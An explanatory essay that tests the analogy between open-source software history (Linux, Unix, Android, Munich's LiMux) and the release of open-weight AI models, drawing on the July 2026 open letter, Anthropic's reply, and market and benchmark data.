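# What the history of open-source software shows about releasing AI model weights

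## The argument from software history and the terms it uses

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may use, study, change and redistribute for any purpose. The movement behind it began in the 1980s, when the programmer Richard Stallman argued that nobody should withhold the knowledge inside a program. Its best-known product, the Linux operating system, now runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones. An open-weight AI model is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that others can download and run it. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen are examples. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether developers should release the weights of their most capable models, and supporters of release often cite the history of software.

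### Source code, compiled programs and licences

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language such as C. A processor cannot run that text directly, so a program called a compiler first translates it into machine code, the elementary instructions that the processor can run. Buyers of commercial software usually receive this compiled program. They can run it but can hardly read it, because the compiler has discarded most of the names and comments that explained the code to other programmers. Anyone who wants to repair a fault or add a feature therefore needs the source code.

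In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, David Siegel (2026) recalls the dispute over who should have source code. Siegel, who later co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, worked next door to Stallman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and at first held the conventional view that software would advance only if companies kept control of their code. In the early decades of computing, however, manufacturers often supplied source code with their machines because customers did much of their own programming, according to Kelkar (2026) in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*. AT&T licensed its Unix operating system to university laboratories for between $150 and $800, and the laboratories adapted it to their needs.

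Copyright gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy and change it, so other people who have the source code still need permission to do either. An open-source licence is a standing permission that the author attaches to the code. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) distinguish two main types in *Untangling AI Openness*. Under a permissive licence, such as MIT, BSD or Apache, a company may build the code into a closed product and has to do little more than credit the original authors. Under a copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License that covers Linux, anyone who distributes a modified version must distribute it under the same terms.

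### How training produces weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and large models have billions of weights or more. Developers set these numbers by training the network rather than writing them by hand. To train a language model, they start with random weights, feed in a passage of text and have the network predict the next word. The training program measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected that error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After a vast number of these steps, the weights hold, in compressed form, much of what the model has learned from its data.

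This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a base model, which developers then fine-tune by training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour, for instance so that it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further.

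Developers who release a model's weights normally include the code needed to run it, but they usually keep the training code and data private. Such a model is open-weight. Open-source AI is a model released with enough code and information about its data, under free terms, for others to study, rebuild and modify it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. As *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) summarises it, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Llama does not qualify, because Meta withholds the training data and code and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, has released fully open models. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 described the meaning of both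 "open-weight" and "open source AI" as contested.

### The letter of July 2026

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, contains the most prominent recent version of the argument from history. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition behind it, which included Meta and Palantir. By August 2 the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Talk of an American ban on Chinese open-weight models prompted the letter. Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power.

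The signatories begin with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s and write that the United States now faces "a similar choice" with AI. The steps below set out their reasoning.

1. Openness won in software. Open-source code supports most of the internet, the systems of the largest technology companies, and critical work in the US military and federal agencies.
2. It won because of openness. Developers around the world could study, modify and improve the code, engineers built on a shared body of knowledge, and public scrutiny proved better for security than secrecy.
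3. Weights share the relevant features. Anyone can download, inspect, modify and run an open-weight model, so a broad community can find its faults and build on it.
4. Restricting the release of weights would therefore be a mistake.

Few people dispute that open-source software is now everywhere, but whether this counts as winning depends on the goal. Kelkar points out that the free software movement set out to free the computer user and ended up freeing developers. It is harder to establish that openness caused the software's success, and the letter offers more assertion than evidence for this. Siegel makes the same claim more confidently, writing of open source that "we have run this experiment before", but an experiment would need a comparison. Linux was free of charge as well as open, and large companies paid people to work on it, so its success alone does not show how much openness contributed.

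The conclusion also assumes that the harm from release stays smaller than the benefit. Microsoft and the other signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Licence terms do not restore that control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. The signatories answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that closed models can also fail or be stolen.

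Siegel answers that the proper measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. This standard is sensible but hard to apply over time. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together increase risk substantially.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, did not sign. In a reply published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would shield American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

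Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures are the right response to worries about distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. On safety, he disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as his main example.

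Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic has a commercial stake too, and he acknowledged that people had accused the company of trying to protect its business.

Both sides reject a ban, so they are closer than the public argument suggested. They still differ about a weaker kind of restriction. A compulsory test before release could block a particular model if failing it has consequences. Whether blocking a model would be a mistake depends on whether the security record of open-source software is a guide to the security of open weights. Amodei wants to settle that question by testing each model.

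### The case that the comparison is weak

The fullest critique of the comparison came earlier, in *Open-Access AI* (2024), an essay for the legal and policy site Lawfare by the electrical engineer Parth Nobel and the law professors Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma. They were responding to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had likened Llama to Linux. They expect only some of the benefits of open-source software to carry over to open weights, because weights without training data give outsiders much less than source code does.

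The argument centers on what kinds of changes an outsider can make. The Open Source Definition requires a developer to supply source code in the form that programmers prefer for modification, and weights only partly meet that need. An engineer can fine-tune Llama to write song lyrics, but would need the original data to retrain it from scratch or move it to a different architecture. Apple, by contrast, could build Darwin, the open-source base of its Mac and iPhone systems, from existing open-source projects because it had their source code.

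The same limit affects how people work together. Open-source developers collaborate mainly through pull requests and forks. In a pull request, someone proposes a change to the upstream project, the original that others copy. Intel and AMD regularly send improvements to Linux this way so that it runs well on their chips, and other users benefit. In a fork, developers take a copy and develop it independently. Nobel and colleagues argue that neither method works properly for a model that is merely open-weight. Contributors cannot confidently propose an improvement if they cannot predict how it will affect the model, and a fine-tuned copy remains tied to the original's architecture and data.

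They draw mixed conclusions from this:

- **Innovation.** Companies can build products on an open model cheaply and without depending on a supplier's prices. Deep flaws in the model still have to wait for the original developer.
- **Safety.** Outsiders can test the model and publish its faults, but without the data they can often only guess at the cause. Determined users can also strip out a model's safeguards for less than $200.
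- **Competition.** Smaller firms gain a starting point, while the original developer keeps control over the next generation.

The essay's claim that nobody outside Meta could have used Llama 2 to build something as good as Llama 3 now looks too strong. Developers can partly get around the missing data through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. But Bengio and colleagues note that distillation still requires an existing teacher model and so cannot directly advance the state of the art.

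In their 2026 article, Nobel and colleagues add two objections. The first is that AI companies release weights for strategic reasons, whereas ideals played a larger part in open-source software. This contrast is not very sharp, because in a 2020 survey they cite, 48.7 percent of open-source contributors said their employer paid them for the work. The second, more serious objection is that an AI system depends on chips, electricity and data as well as code, and a few companies control much of the supply. Someone who obtains the weights may still lack most of what they need to produce a successor.

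### How to test an argument by analogy

An argument by analogy starts with two things that are alike in certain known ways and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who reasoned in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid lacked a reason to think that these features make a planet habitable, and listing more resemblances would not have helped him much.

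The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. In the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature in question. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. For open weights, this means finding out what caused an outcome in software history and then checking whether that cause is present. If Linux succeeded because thousands of programmers could read and correct it, its success supports releasing weights only to the extent that people can read and correct a model.

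An argument from analogy does not always require causal knowledge. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, but he could propose an experiment to test his prediction. A government cannot release a powerful model as a trial and then withdraw it, so it has good reason to require stronger support for the analogy with software before relying on it.

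The same test applies to cases in which openness did harm. A failed analogy also does not prove the opposite conclusion. Even if the success of Linux were irrelevant to AI, releasing weights might still be wise for other reasons.

Four differences between source code and weights could break the connection.

**Readability.** A programmer can read source code and follow what it does. Siegel calls weights "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain". Researchers can study a model's behaviour and probe its internal workings, but they cannot review its weights line by line.

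One person with an ordinary computer can write useful software. Leading AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that the compromise between community and commerce that served software well is breaking down for the largest models, and that open AI will need support from public institutions.

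**Repair.** When someone finds a fault in open-source software, a programmer can often locate the faulty lines and publish a patch, a change that repairs software already in use. A fault in a model has no obvious location. The developer can publish better weights but cannot make anyone adopt them. Software users also neglect updates, but they usually have a reason to install them because the fault endangers their own machines. Someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

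**Capability.** Critics of release say that a released model gives its user a capability that a research paper only describes, and Siegel grants that this difference is real. The difference between models and software is less clear, because an encryption program or a hacking tool also gives its user a capability immediately, though a narrower one than a general-purpose model that users can retrain for new tasks.

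## Linux and the claim that open models will become standard infrastructure

Supporters of open weights cite Linux more often than any other example. Linux is an operating system, the program that manages a computer's hardware so that other programs can run on it. It started in 1991 as a student's hobby and later replaced Unix, an operating system that some of the world's largest computer companies sold.

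### How Linux replaced Unix on servers

AT&T's Bell Laboratories began work on Unix in 1969. By the 1980s Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others were selling their own versions, mainly for their own machines. In August 1991 Linus Torvalds, an undergraduate in Finland, announced that he was writing a free Unix-like system, later called Linux, for ordinary PCs. He wrote the kernel, the core of the system, and took the compiler and other tools from Stallman's GNU project, which had almost everything except a working kernel. Dozens of programmers helped him over the internet, and by the end of 1992 they had a usable system. Companies such as Red Hat then began selling it on CD with manuals and technical support. West and Dedrick (2001), in *Open Source Standardization*, traced the rise of Linux while it was still under way.

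Linux did best on servers, the machines that deliver web pages, handle e-mail and store files for other computers. The market research firm IDC estimated each system's share of the server operating systems shipped worldwide:

| System | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT/2000 | 18% | 35% | 38% | 41% |
| Linux | 0% | 7% | 25% | 27% |
| Unix, all versions | 25% | 21% | 17% | 14% |
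| Novell NetWare | 35% | 27% | 19% | 17% |
| Other | 22% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Total shipped | 2.2 million | 3.5 million | 5.4 million | 6.1 million |

Unix lost share, but the market almost tripled, so Unix companies shipped about 850,000 copies in 2000, up from 550,000 in 1995. Linux mainly met new demand in these years, much of it from the internet. West and Dedrick report that internet uses accounted for 40 percent of spending on Linux servers in 1999. Early users included internet providers, students and computer scientists, who had little invested in an older system. IDC's figures probably understate Linux use because they leave out free downloads, as Mitchell (2001) pointed out in *Open War*. Linux had only 1.5 percent of desktop shipments in 2000.

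Linux took many more years to replace Unix at the top of the market. In November 2017 it ran on all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to the Linux Foundation's *Linux Runs All of the World's Fastest Supercomputers* (2017). The foundation, which promotes Linux, also put Linux's share of public cloud work at 90 percent.

### Zuckerberg's version of the argument

Mark Zuckerberg applied this history to AI in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay that Meta published in July 2024 alongside its model Llama 3.1 405B. He used "open source" to mean downloadable weights. He began with the companies that had invested heavily in closed versions of Unix when few people could imagine another way to develop such advanced software. He wrote that Linux first became popular because developers could modify it and it cost less, and that it later became more advanced and more secure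 than any closed Unix, with more companies building products around it.

Zuckerberg expected AI to develop much as Linux had. Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models in 2023, Llama 3 was competitive with the best in 2024, and he expected Llama to lead the industry from 2025. He thought developers would choose open models because they could fine-tune them, keep their data private and avoid dependence on one supplier. They could also run Llama 3.1 405B for about half the price of a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. As more developers chose open models, other companies would build tools and services for them, and they would become the standard. Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not sell access to them. It also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform, the way its phone apps depended on Apple's.

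The forecast about Llama failed. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, recounts that Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and kept its 2026 model Muse Spark closed. The wider claim that open models will become standard infrastructure could still prove true without Meta, and Chinese companies soon released stronger open models. It depends on whether the causes of Linux's success are also present for AI. Zuckerberg named two of these causes, low cost and freedom to modify, and West and Dedrick found several others.

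### Cheap hardware

Unix companies sold expensive machines, while Linux ran on Intel PCs, which were cheap because manufacturers made so many of them. The clothing chain Burlington Coat Factory, for example, bought 1,250 PCs running Linux to manage its 264 stores. IDC estimated in September 1999 that users had built almost 40 percent of Linux servers themselves.

Microsoft's closed system ran on the same cheap PCs as Linux, and its share of the server market rose from 18 to 41 percent in five years. Because a closed product could also use cheap PCs to gain on Unix, the part of Linux's growth that came from them is weak evidence that openness helps adoption.

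Open models have no hardware advantage over closed ones, because both run on the same kinds of specialised chips, and the largest open models need a great many of them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), and RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best for a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. The difficulty with open models that developers named most often in Mozilla's survey was the cost of infrastructure and computing. *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that few organisations can currently supply the computing power, further training and oversight that models need.

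Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the best AI systems within a year.

Open models are often cheaper to use even without cheaper hardware, partly because several hosting companies can offer the same model and compete on price. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found prices 70 to 90 percent below those of equally capable closed models. Closed developers can cut prices too. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, shortly before releasing the weights, it charged half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

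### Incompatible versions of Unix

The two main families of Unix, from AT&T and the University of California at Berkeley, had different application programming interfaces, the sets of commands that programs use to request services from the operating system. A customer who had paid for software on one version often had to rewrite parts of it for another. In 1981 an engineers' association began work on a common specification, POSIX, but according to Mitchell, the versions from Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard were still partly incompatible twenty years later. Linux followed POSIX and belonged to no single vendor. Burlington's head of technology said Linux was unifying Unix as nothing had before.

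AI models have little of this problem. An application sends text to a model and receives text back, and many providers accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes trying Moonshot's model on launch day with a general-purpose command for such services. The company OpenRouter also gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues examined OpenRouter's records in *State of AI* (2025) and found that new open models could gain substantial traffic within weeks. By late 2025, no single model held more than a quarter of the open-model traffic.

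Easy switching helps open models attract users, but it also makes it hard for any of them to become a standard. Companies stayed with Linux partly because their programs depended on it, and few applications depend as much on one model. AI's closest equivalent to POSIX, the standard interface for Unix-like systems, is the request format of OpenAI, whose best models are closed.

Customers may still come to depend on the products around a model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysts at SemiAnalysis prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's tools, such as its coding agent Claude Code. If many businesses organised their work around one company's tools, an open alternative could gain some of the appeal that Linux had for Unix customers.

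### A mature design and a moving frontier

Torvalds modeled Linux on Unix, so he did not have to invent a new kind of operating system. Unix was more than twenty years old, the published POSIX standard described how such a system should behave, and universities had trained many people to use it. Software companies could adapt their Unix programs to Linux without much trouble. Unix also changed slowly enough for volunteers to catch up and keep pace.

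Developers of open models have to keep up with closed models that keep improving. At its launch on October 23, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Six weeks later the gap to the top closed models was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of that change may be due to the index, because its tests differ between versions.

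In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) therefore used a different index that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grew because 29 days had passed without another open model overtaking it. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

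Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months on its general index between January and May 2026, but was six to seven months on a separate index of hacking ability in October. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test. In *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives a range of 6 to 18 months for the whole history of open models. None of these estimates can fully account for models that laboratories keep to themselves.

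The lag may be getting shorter. Cloutier and colleagues divide the recent history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They conclude that this time has roughly halved with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models in September 2024. In the current era of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three eras are a small sample, though, and by the time open models match the first model of an era, the closed developers have usually released better ones.

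Supporters of open models reply that most users do not need the best model, only one that is good enough. RedMonk sets that threshold at the level of the closed models of November 2025, which were far more useful than earlier ones, and judges that open models crossed it between April and the summer of 2026. The history of Linux supports this reply. In 2001 Linux struggled to use more than four processors at once, while Sun sold machines with 64. Many companies ran their websites on Linux anyway because they did not need such large machines. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to spread in a similar way through repetitive business tasks.

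The reply is weaker where the work keeps changing. People give better models longer and harder tasks, so a model that was good enough for last year's work may fail at this year's. Mozilla estimated, using the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, that open and closed models could both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours and that neither could reliably handle tasks of more than twelve hours. The closed model's advantage lay between those limits, which both rise with each generation. Many customers evidently pay for such an advantage, as Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since May 2025.

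### Companies that sold complements

A complement is a product that sells better when another product becomes cheaper. IBM sold servers, databases and consulting, which its customers could use with a free operating system. In December 2000 it promised to spend $1 billion on developing and promoting Linux in 2001. IBM's own version of Unix was well behind Sun's, so it had relatively little to lose, and a stronger Linux would hurt both Sun and Microsoft. Dan Frye, who led IBM's 200-member Linux team, told Mitchell that the company would continue to make billions from proprietary software. Intel invested in Red Hat and other Linux companies because Linux helped it sell server processors. PC makers wanted to depend less on Microsoft.

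This money changed who wrote Linux. In 2001 Mitchell described the kernel project as the work of about 100 core volunteers, although Torvalds already had a job at the chip company Transmeta. By the 2010s the Linux Foundation's regular reports on kernel development attributed most changes to people who worked for companies. Company employees did much of the work that made Linux suitable for large businesses.

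Openness helped attract these companies. West and Dedrick note that a vendor could adopt Linux without depending on a competitor, and could share development costs with others. Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, NEC and 15 other companies put more than $20 million into a joint laboratory. But openness alone was not enough. Free versions of Berkeley's Unix also had public source code and ran on PCs, but they never attracted comparable commercial support. Their developers first had to fight for the right to publish the code, and they worked in smaller, more tightly organised groups.

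Of the causes of Linux's success, support from companies that sell related products is the most clearly present in AI. Nvidia, Dell and IBM, which sell chips, servers and consulting, all signed the open letter of July 2026. Alibaba and Google rent out computing power. A Letter a Day, a business newsletter, puts Nvidia's investment in open-weight models at $26 billion. The Chinese government, for its own reasons, also supports open models, and according to RedMonk it helps to finance their developers through an $8 billion fund. *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* attributes the Chinese strategy partly to a shortage of computing power. Chinese companies cannot easily serve customers worldwide from their own data centres, but they can give their models away and so lower the price of what American companies sell.

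Companies that supported Linux paid for parts of one shared system, and the others could carry on if one of them left. An AI company, by contrast, usually pays for a whole model and decides each time whether to release the next one. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said of such models in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." On December 1, 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo. Meta had meanwhile moved away from releasing the weights of its models.

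### Use, revenue and status as a standard

Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which compiles OpenRouter's daily figures for the ten largest developers, shows open models with a share of about 60 percent by mid-June 2026. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

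TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles 1 to 2 percent of the world's AI tokens and says the service leans towards open models. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps, businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and much of the use of open models, including models that companies run on their own machines. Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, against about 6 trillion for the ten developers in the June compilation. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, call the platform representative but acknowledge that it misses some patterns of use elsewhere.

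Surveys avoid some of these problems. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79 percent of developers used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning regular use in a finished product or service, 12 percentage points less often than closed models.

According to Mozilla's announcement of its report, open models account for roughly a third of use but 4 percent of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report for a usage share of 20 percent, so the usage figure is uncertain. If the use and revenue figures cover the same market, open models earn between a twelfth and a sixth as much per token as closed ones.

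The use of Linux continued to grow despite low revenue, even as the shares of Red Hat, VA Linux and Caldera lost between 93 and 97 percent of their peak value by the end of 2000. IBM and Intel, which earned their money elsewhere, continued to support it. Developers of open models may need revenue more, because they have to pay for expensive training repeatedly to keep up with the frontier. Lambert thinks their long-term prospects depend more on economics than on ability.

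Linux became a standard when other companies adapted their products to it. Oracle and IBM rewrote their databases to run on Linux, and Intel helped programmers prepare Linux for a new processor. These investments gave customers more reason to choose Linux and made it harder to leave. No open model has reached this position. Two DeepSeek models had more than half of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024, but within a year five to seven models from several developers shared most of it. Terms of use also change, as when Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than K2.

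Open models could still become standard infrastructure as a group. A business might rely on some capable open model being available, and switch whenever a better one appeared. That would be a looser standard than Linux, since other companies would have little reason to adapt their products to any particular model.

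## Where open-source software lost or only shared the market

Linux took over servers, but most desktop and laptop users still use Windows or macOS. Phones and online services contain a lot of open-source code, yet the companies that sell them usually keep control of the finished product. Comparing these markets with servers helps identify what made openness work on servers, because much of the code was the same but the results were very different.

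### Desktop Linux

Linux had 1.5 percent of desktop shipments in 2000 and was still rare on PCs a quarter of a century later. It's FOSS's *Linux Market Share Statistics* (2026) puts it at 2.88 percent of desktop use early in 2026, against 66.83 percent for Windows. These figures come from StatCounter, which counts page views on more than a million websites, so they estimate how much browsing people do on Linux rather than how many people use it.

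StatCounter's figure for Linux's desktop share in North America rose from 5.52 percent in June 2026 to 10.65 percent in July, which Linuxiac's *Linux Desktop Market Share Surpasses 10% in North America* (2026) called a major milestone. Much of the rise probably came from reclassifying existing traffic. In June StatCounter could not identify the operating system behind 9.24 percent of the region's desktop page views, and this "Unknown" category shrank as Linux grew. Linux Magazine's *Linux Surpasses Double-Digit Market Share* (2026) quotes the likely but unconfirmed explanation that many Linux users have privacy browsers or VPNs that conceal details of their machines, and that StatCounter began to count some of this traffic as Linux. The data were also unstable, since TechSpot (2026) had reported a share of 10.61 percent for June before StatCounter corrected that month's figures.

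Windows Latest (2026) attributes Linux's reported desktop share of over 10 percent in North America to automated traffic, because bots and AI agents often run on Linux. In North American data from the internet company Cloudflare, Linux had about 4.7 percent of the desktop traffic that was probably human, but 16 percent of all desktop traffic with bots included. Slashdot's *Linux Desktop Market Share Surpasses 10% in North America* (2026) gives Linux 11.87 percent in the United States and 3.83 percent in Canada for July. This gap also makes a mass departure from Windows unlikely, since a real change of habits would probably have appeared in both countries.

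*Linux vuelve a superar el 6% de cuota en PC según StatCounter* (Pomeyrol, 2026) reports that Linux's worldwide PC share rose from 3.81 percent in May to 8.76 percent in August, fell to 4.54 percent in September and rose again to 6.12 percent in the latest figures. Linux has clearly grown over a longer period. *Is open source eating proprietary?* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated statistical analysis, calculates an average share of 0.68 percent for 2009 and 4.99 percent for the year to October 2026, although the doubtful summer months inflate the second number.

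Windows Latest attributes Linux's low share to the fact that most PCs come with Windows, while people have to install Linux themselves. This cannot be the whole reason, because Google's ChromeOS, which uses the Linux kernel and comes preinstalled on laptops, had only 2.06 percent of North American desktop use in July. Many programs that people need exist only for Windows or macOS, and someone who cannot program gains little from permission to change the code. Programmers are far more likely to use Linux. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 27.8 percent of respondents used Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, personally.

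### Munich's move to Linux and back

Office software adds another difficulty, because people exchange documents with Microsoft Office users, and a file may lose its layout when opened in a different program. Many users cope with this. The developers of LibreOffice, a free office suite, estimated in November 2026 that it had about 100 million users. The problem is bigger for a public authority, which exchanges documents with many others.

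The city of Munich announced in 2004 that it would move its staff from Windows to its own version of Linux, called LiMux. Silicon UK's *Munich Approves €49.3m Windows 10 Migration Plan* reports that the rollout ended in 2013 and reached about 14,800 of the city's 29,000 users. In 2012 the mayor, Christian Ude, said LiMux had saved more than €4 million in licence fees. A case study from Ubuntu, the version of Linux that the city adapted, puts the project's total cost at €23 million by August 2013, compared with an estimated €34 million for upgrading to Windows 7 and new versions of Microsoft Office. Ubuntu's developer had an interest in that comparison, and the estimate was never tested because the city didn't carry out that upgrade.

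In November 2017 the council voted to go back to Windows. The governing coalition of the Social Democrats and the conservative CSU voted in favour, and the Greens, the FDP and the ÖDP voted against. According to Silicon UK, the city expected to spend €49.3 million on 29,000 Windows 10 desktops, as part of an €89 million computing overhaul, and to finish in late 2022 or early 2023. That is about €1,700 per computer, compared with roughly €1,600 for the move to Linux, though the two budgets probably covered different things.

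People still disagree about why Munich went back to Windows. In The Register's *Munich council* (2017), the councillor Anne Hübner said the city had spent "a lot of money looking for workarounds" that eventually failed. Kristina Frank of the CSU said Munich had great difficulty communicating with other authorities and had fallen behind because it had to develop everything itself. About 40 percent of users already had Windows machines by then, and CIO Dive reports that supporters of the return wanted the city to stop maintaining two systems.

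Karl-Heinz Schneider, who led LiMux, called the decision political rather than technical, according to It's FOSS's *Munich Is Ditching Linux For Purely Political Reasons*. Microsoft had moved its German headquarters to Munich the year before, and some people suspected a deal, but It's FOSS could not confirm the rumour. Only a minority of staff had severe problems that they thought Windows would solve. The vote is therefore poor evidence that Linux was unfit for office work, and better evidence of how much one city must do alone when the authorities around it use other software.

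### Android and hosted services

Android, which also has a Linux kernel, is open source's largest success with ordinary consumers. The Stochastic Parrot puts its average share of phone use at 69 percent over the year to October 2026, down from a peak of 79 percent in 2018. Google publishes the core of the system, and any manufacturer may adapt it without asking Google. But most Android phones also carry Google Play Services, closed software that many apps rely on for functions such as notifications and location. Manufacturers need Google's agreement to offer these services, and Huawei lost access to them. According to Windows Latest, independent versions of Android have no noticeable market share, again because people would have to install them.

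Online services keep even more from the user. A web application runs on the provider's computers, so its users never receive a copy of the program. The provider may have built the service entirely from open-source code and changed much of it. The GNU General Public License requires only those who distribute a program to share their changes, and running it on one's own servers does not count as distribution. Some projects later changed their licences for this reason. Even with the complete source code, a user would still lack the provider's data, servers and staff.

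Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that companies controlling distribution, infrastructure or the customer relationship profit when the software around them becomes free. Amazon's cloud business, for example, grew around open-source software that Amazon did not own.

### Conditions for success

Open-source software has done best where the people choosing it could modify it or pay someone who could. Those people are not always the users. Hardly any phone owners could change Android's code, but manufacturers choose the system that goes on a phone, and they employ engineers. Being able to modify the software is not enough for success, however. Munich had programmers and adapted Ubuntu to its needs, but it then had to maintain much of the result by itself, whereas companies that improved Linux for servers shared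 the work.

Openness also worked well for infrastructure that many companies needed but none wanted to compete on, such as the Linux kernel. It sometimes worked where companies did compete. Databases were Oracle's main product, but the open-source database MySQL became one of the most popular alternatives, and Oracle eventually acquired its developer. A shared interest did not guarantee success, however. PC makers wanted to depend less on Microsoft and could have backed Linux on desktops as well as servers, but their customers wanted to run Windows programs.

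Open source was at a disadvantage when customers depended on compatibility and support, but support proved easier to supply. Large companies needed someone to call when a Linux server failed, and Red Hat and IBM sold them that service. Compatibility was harder because Microsoft controlled the products that others had to work with. Still, the French National Gendarmerie, a police force that also has to deal with other authorities, adopted an open-source office suite in 2005. It began moving to its own version of Ubuntu in 2008 and was still updating it in December 2024. The timing helped, because Microsoft was replacing Windows XP with Windows Vista and the Gendarmerie would have had to retrain its staff even if it had stayed with Windows.

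AI models meet these conditions only in part. App developers and hosting companies can fine-tune an open model and offer the result to people who couldn't do so themselves, much as manufacturers do with Android. The record of software is less encouraging on shared infrastructure. Nvidia and the cloud companies benefit when models become cheap, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot compete mainly on the model itself.

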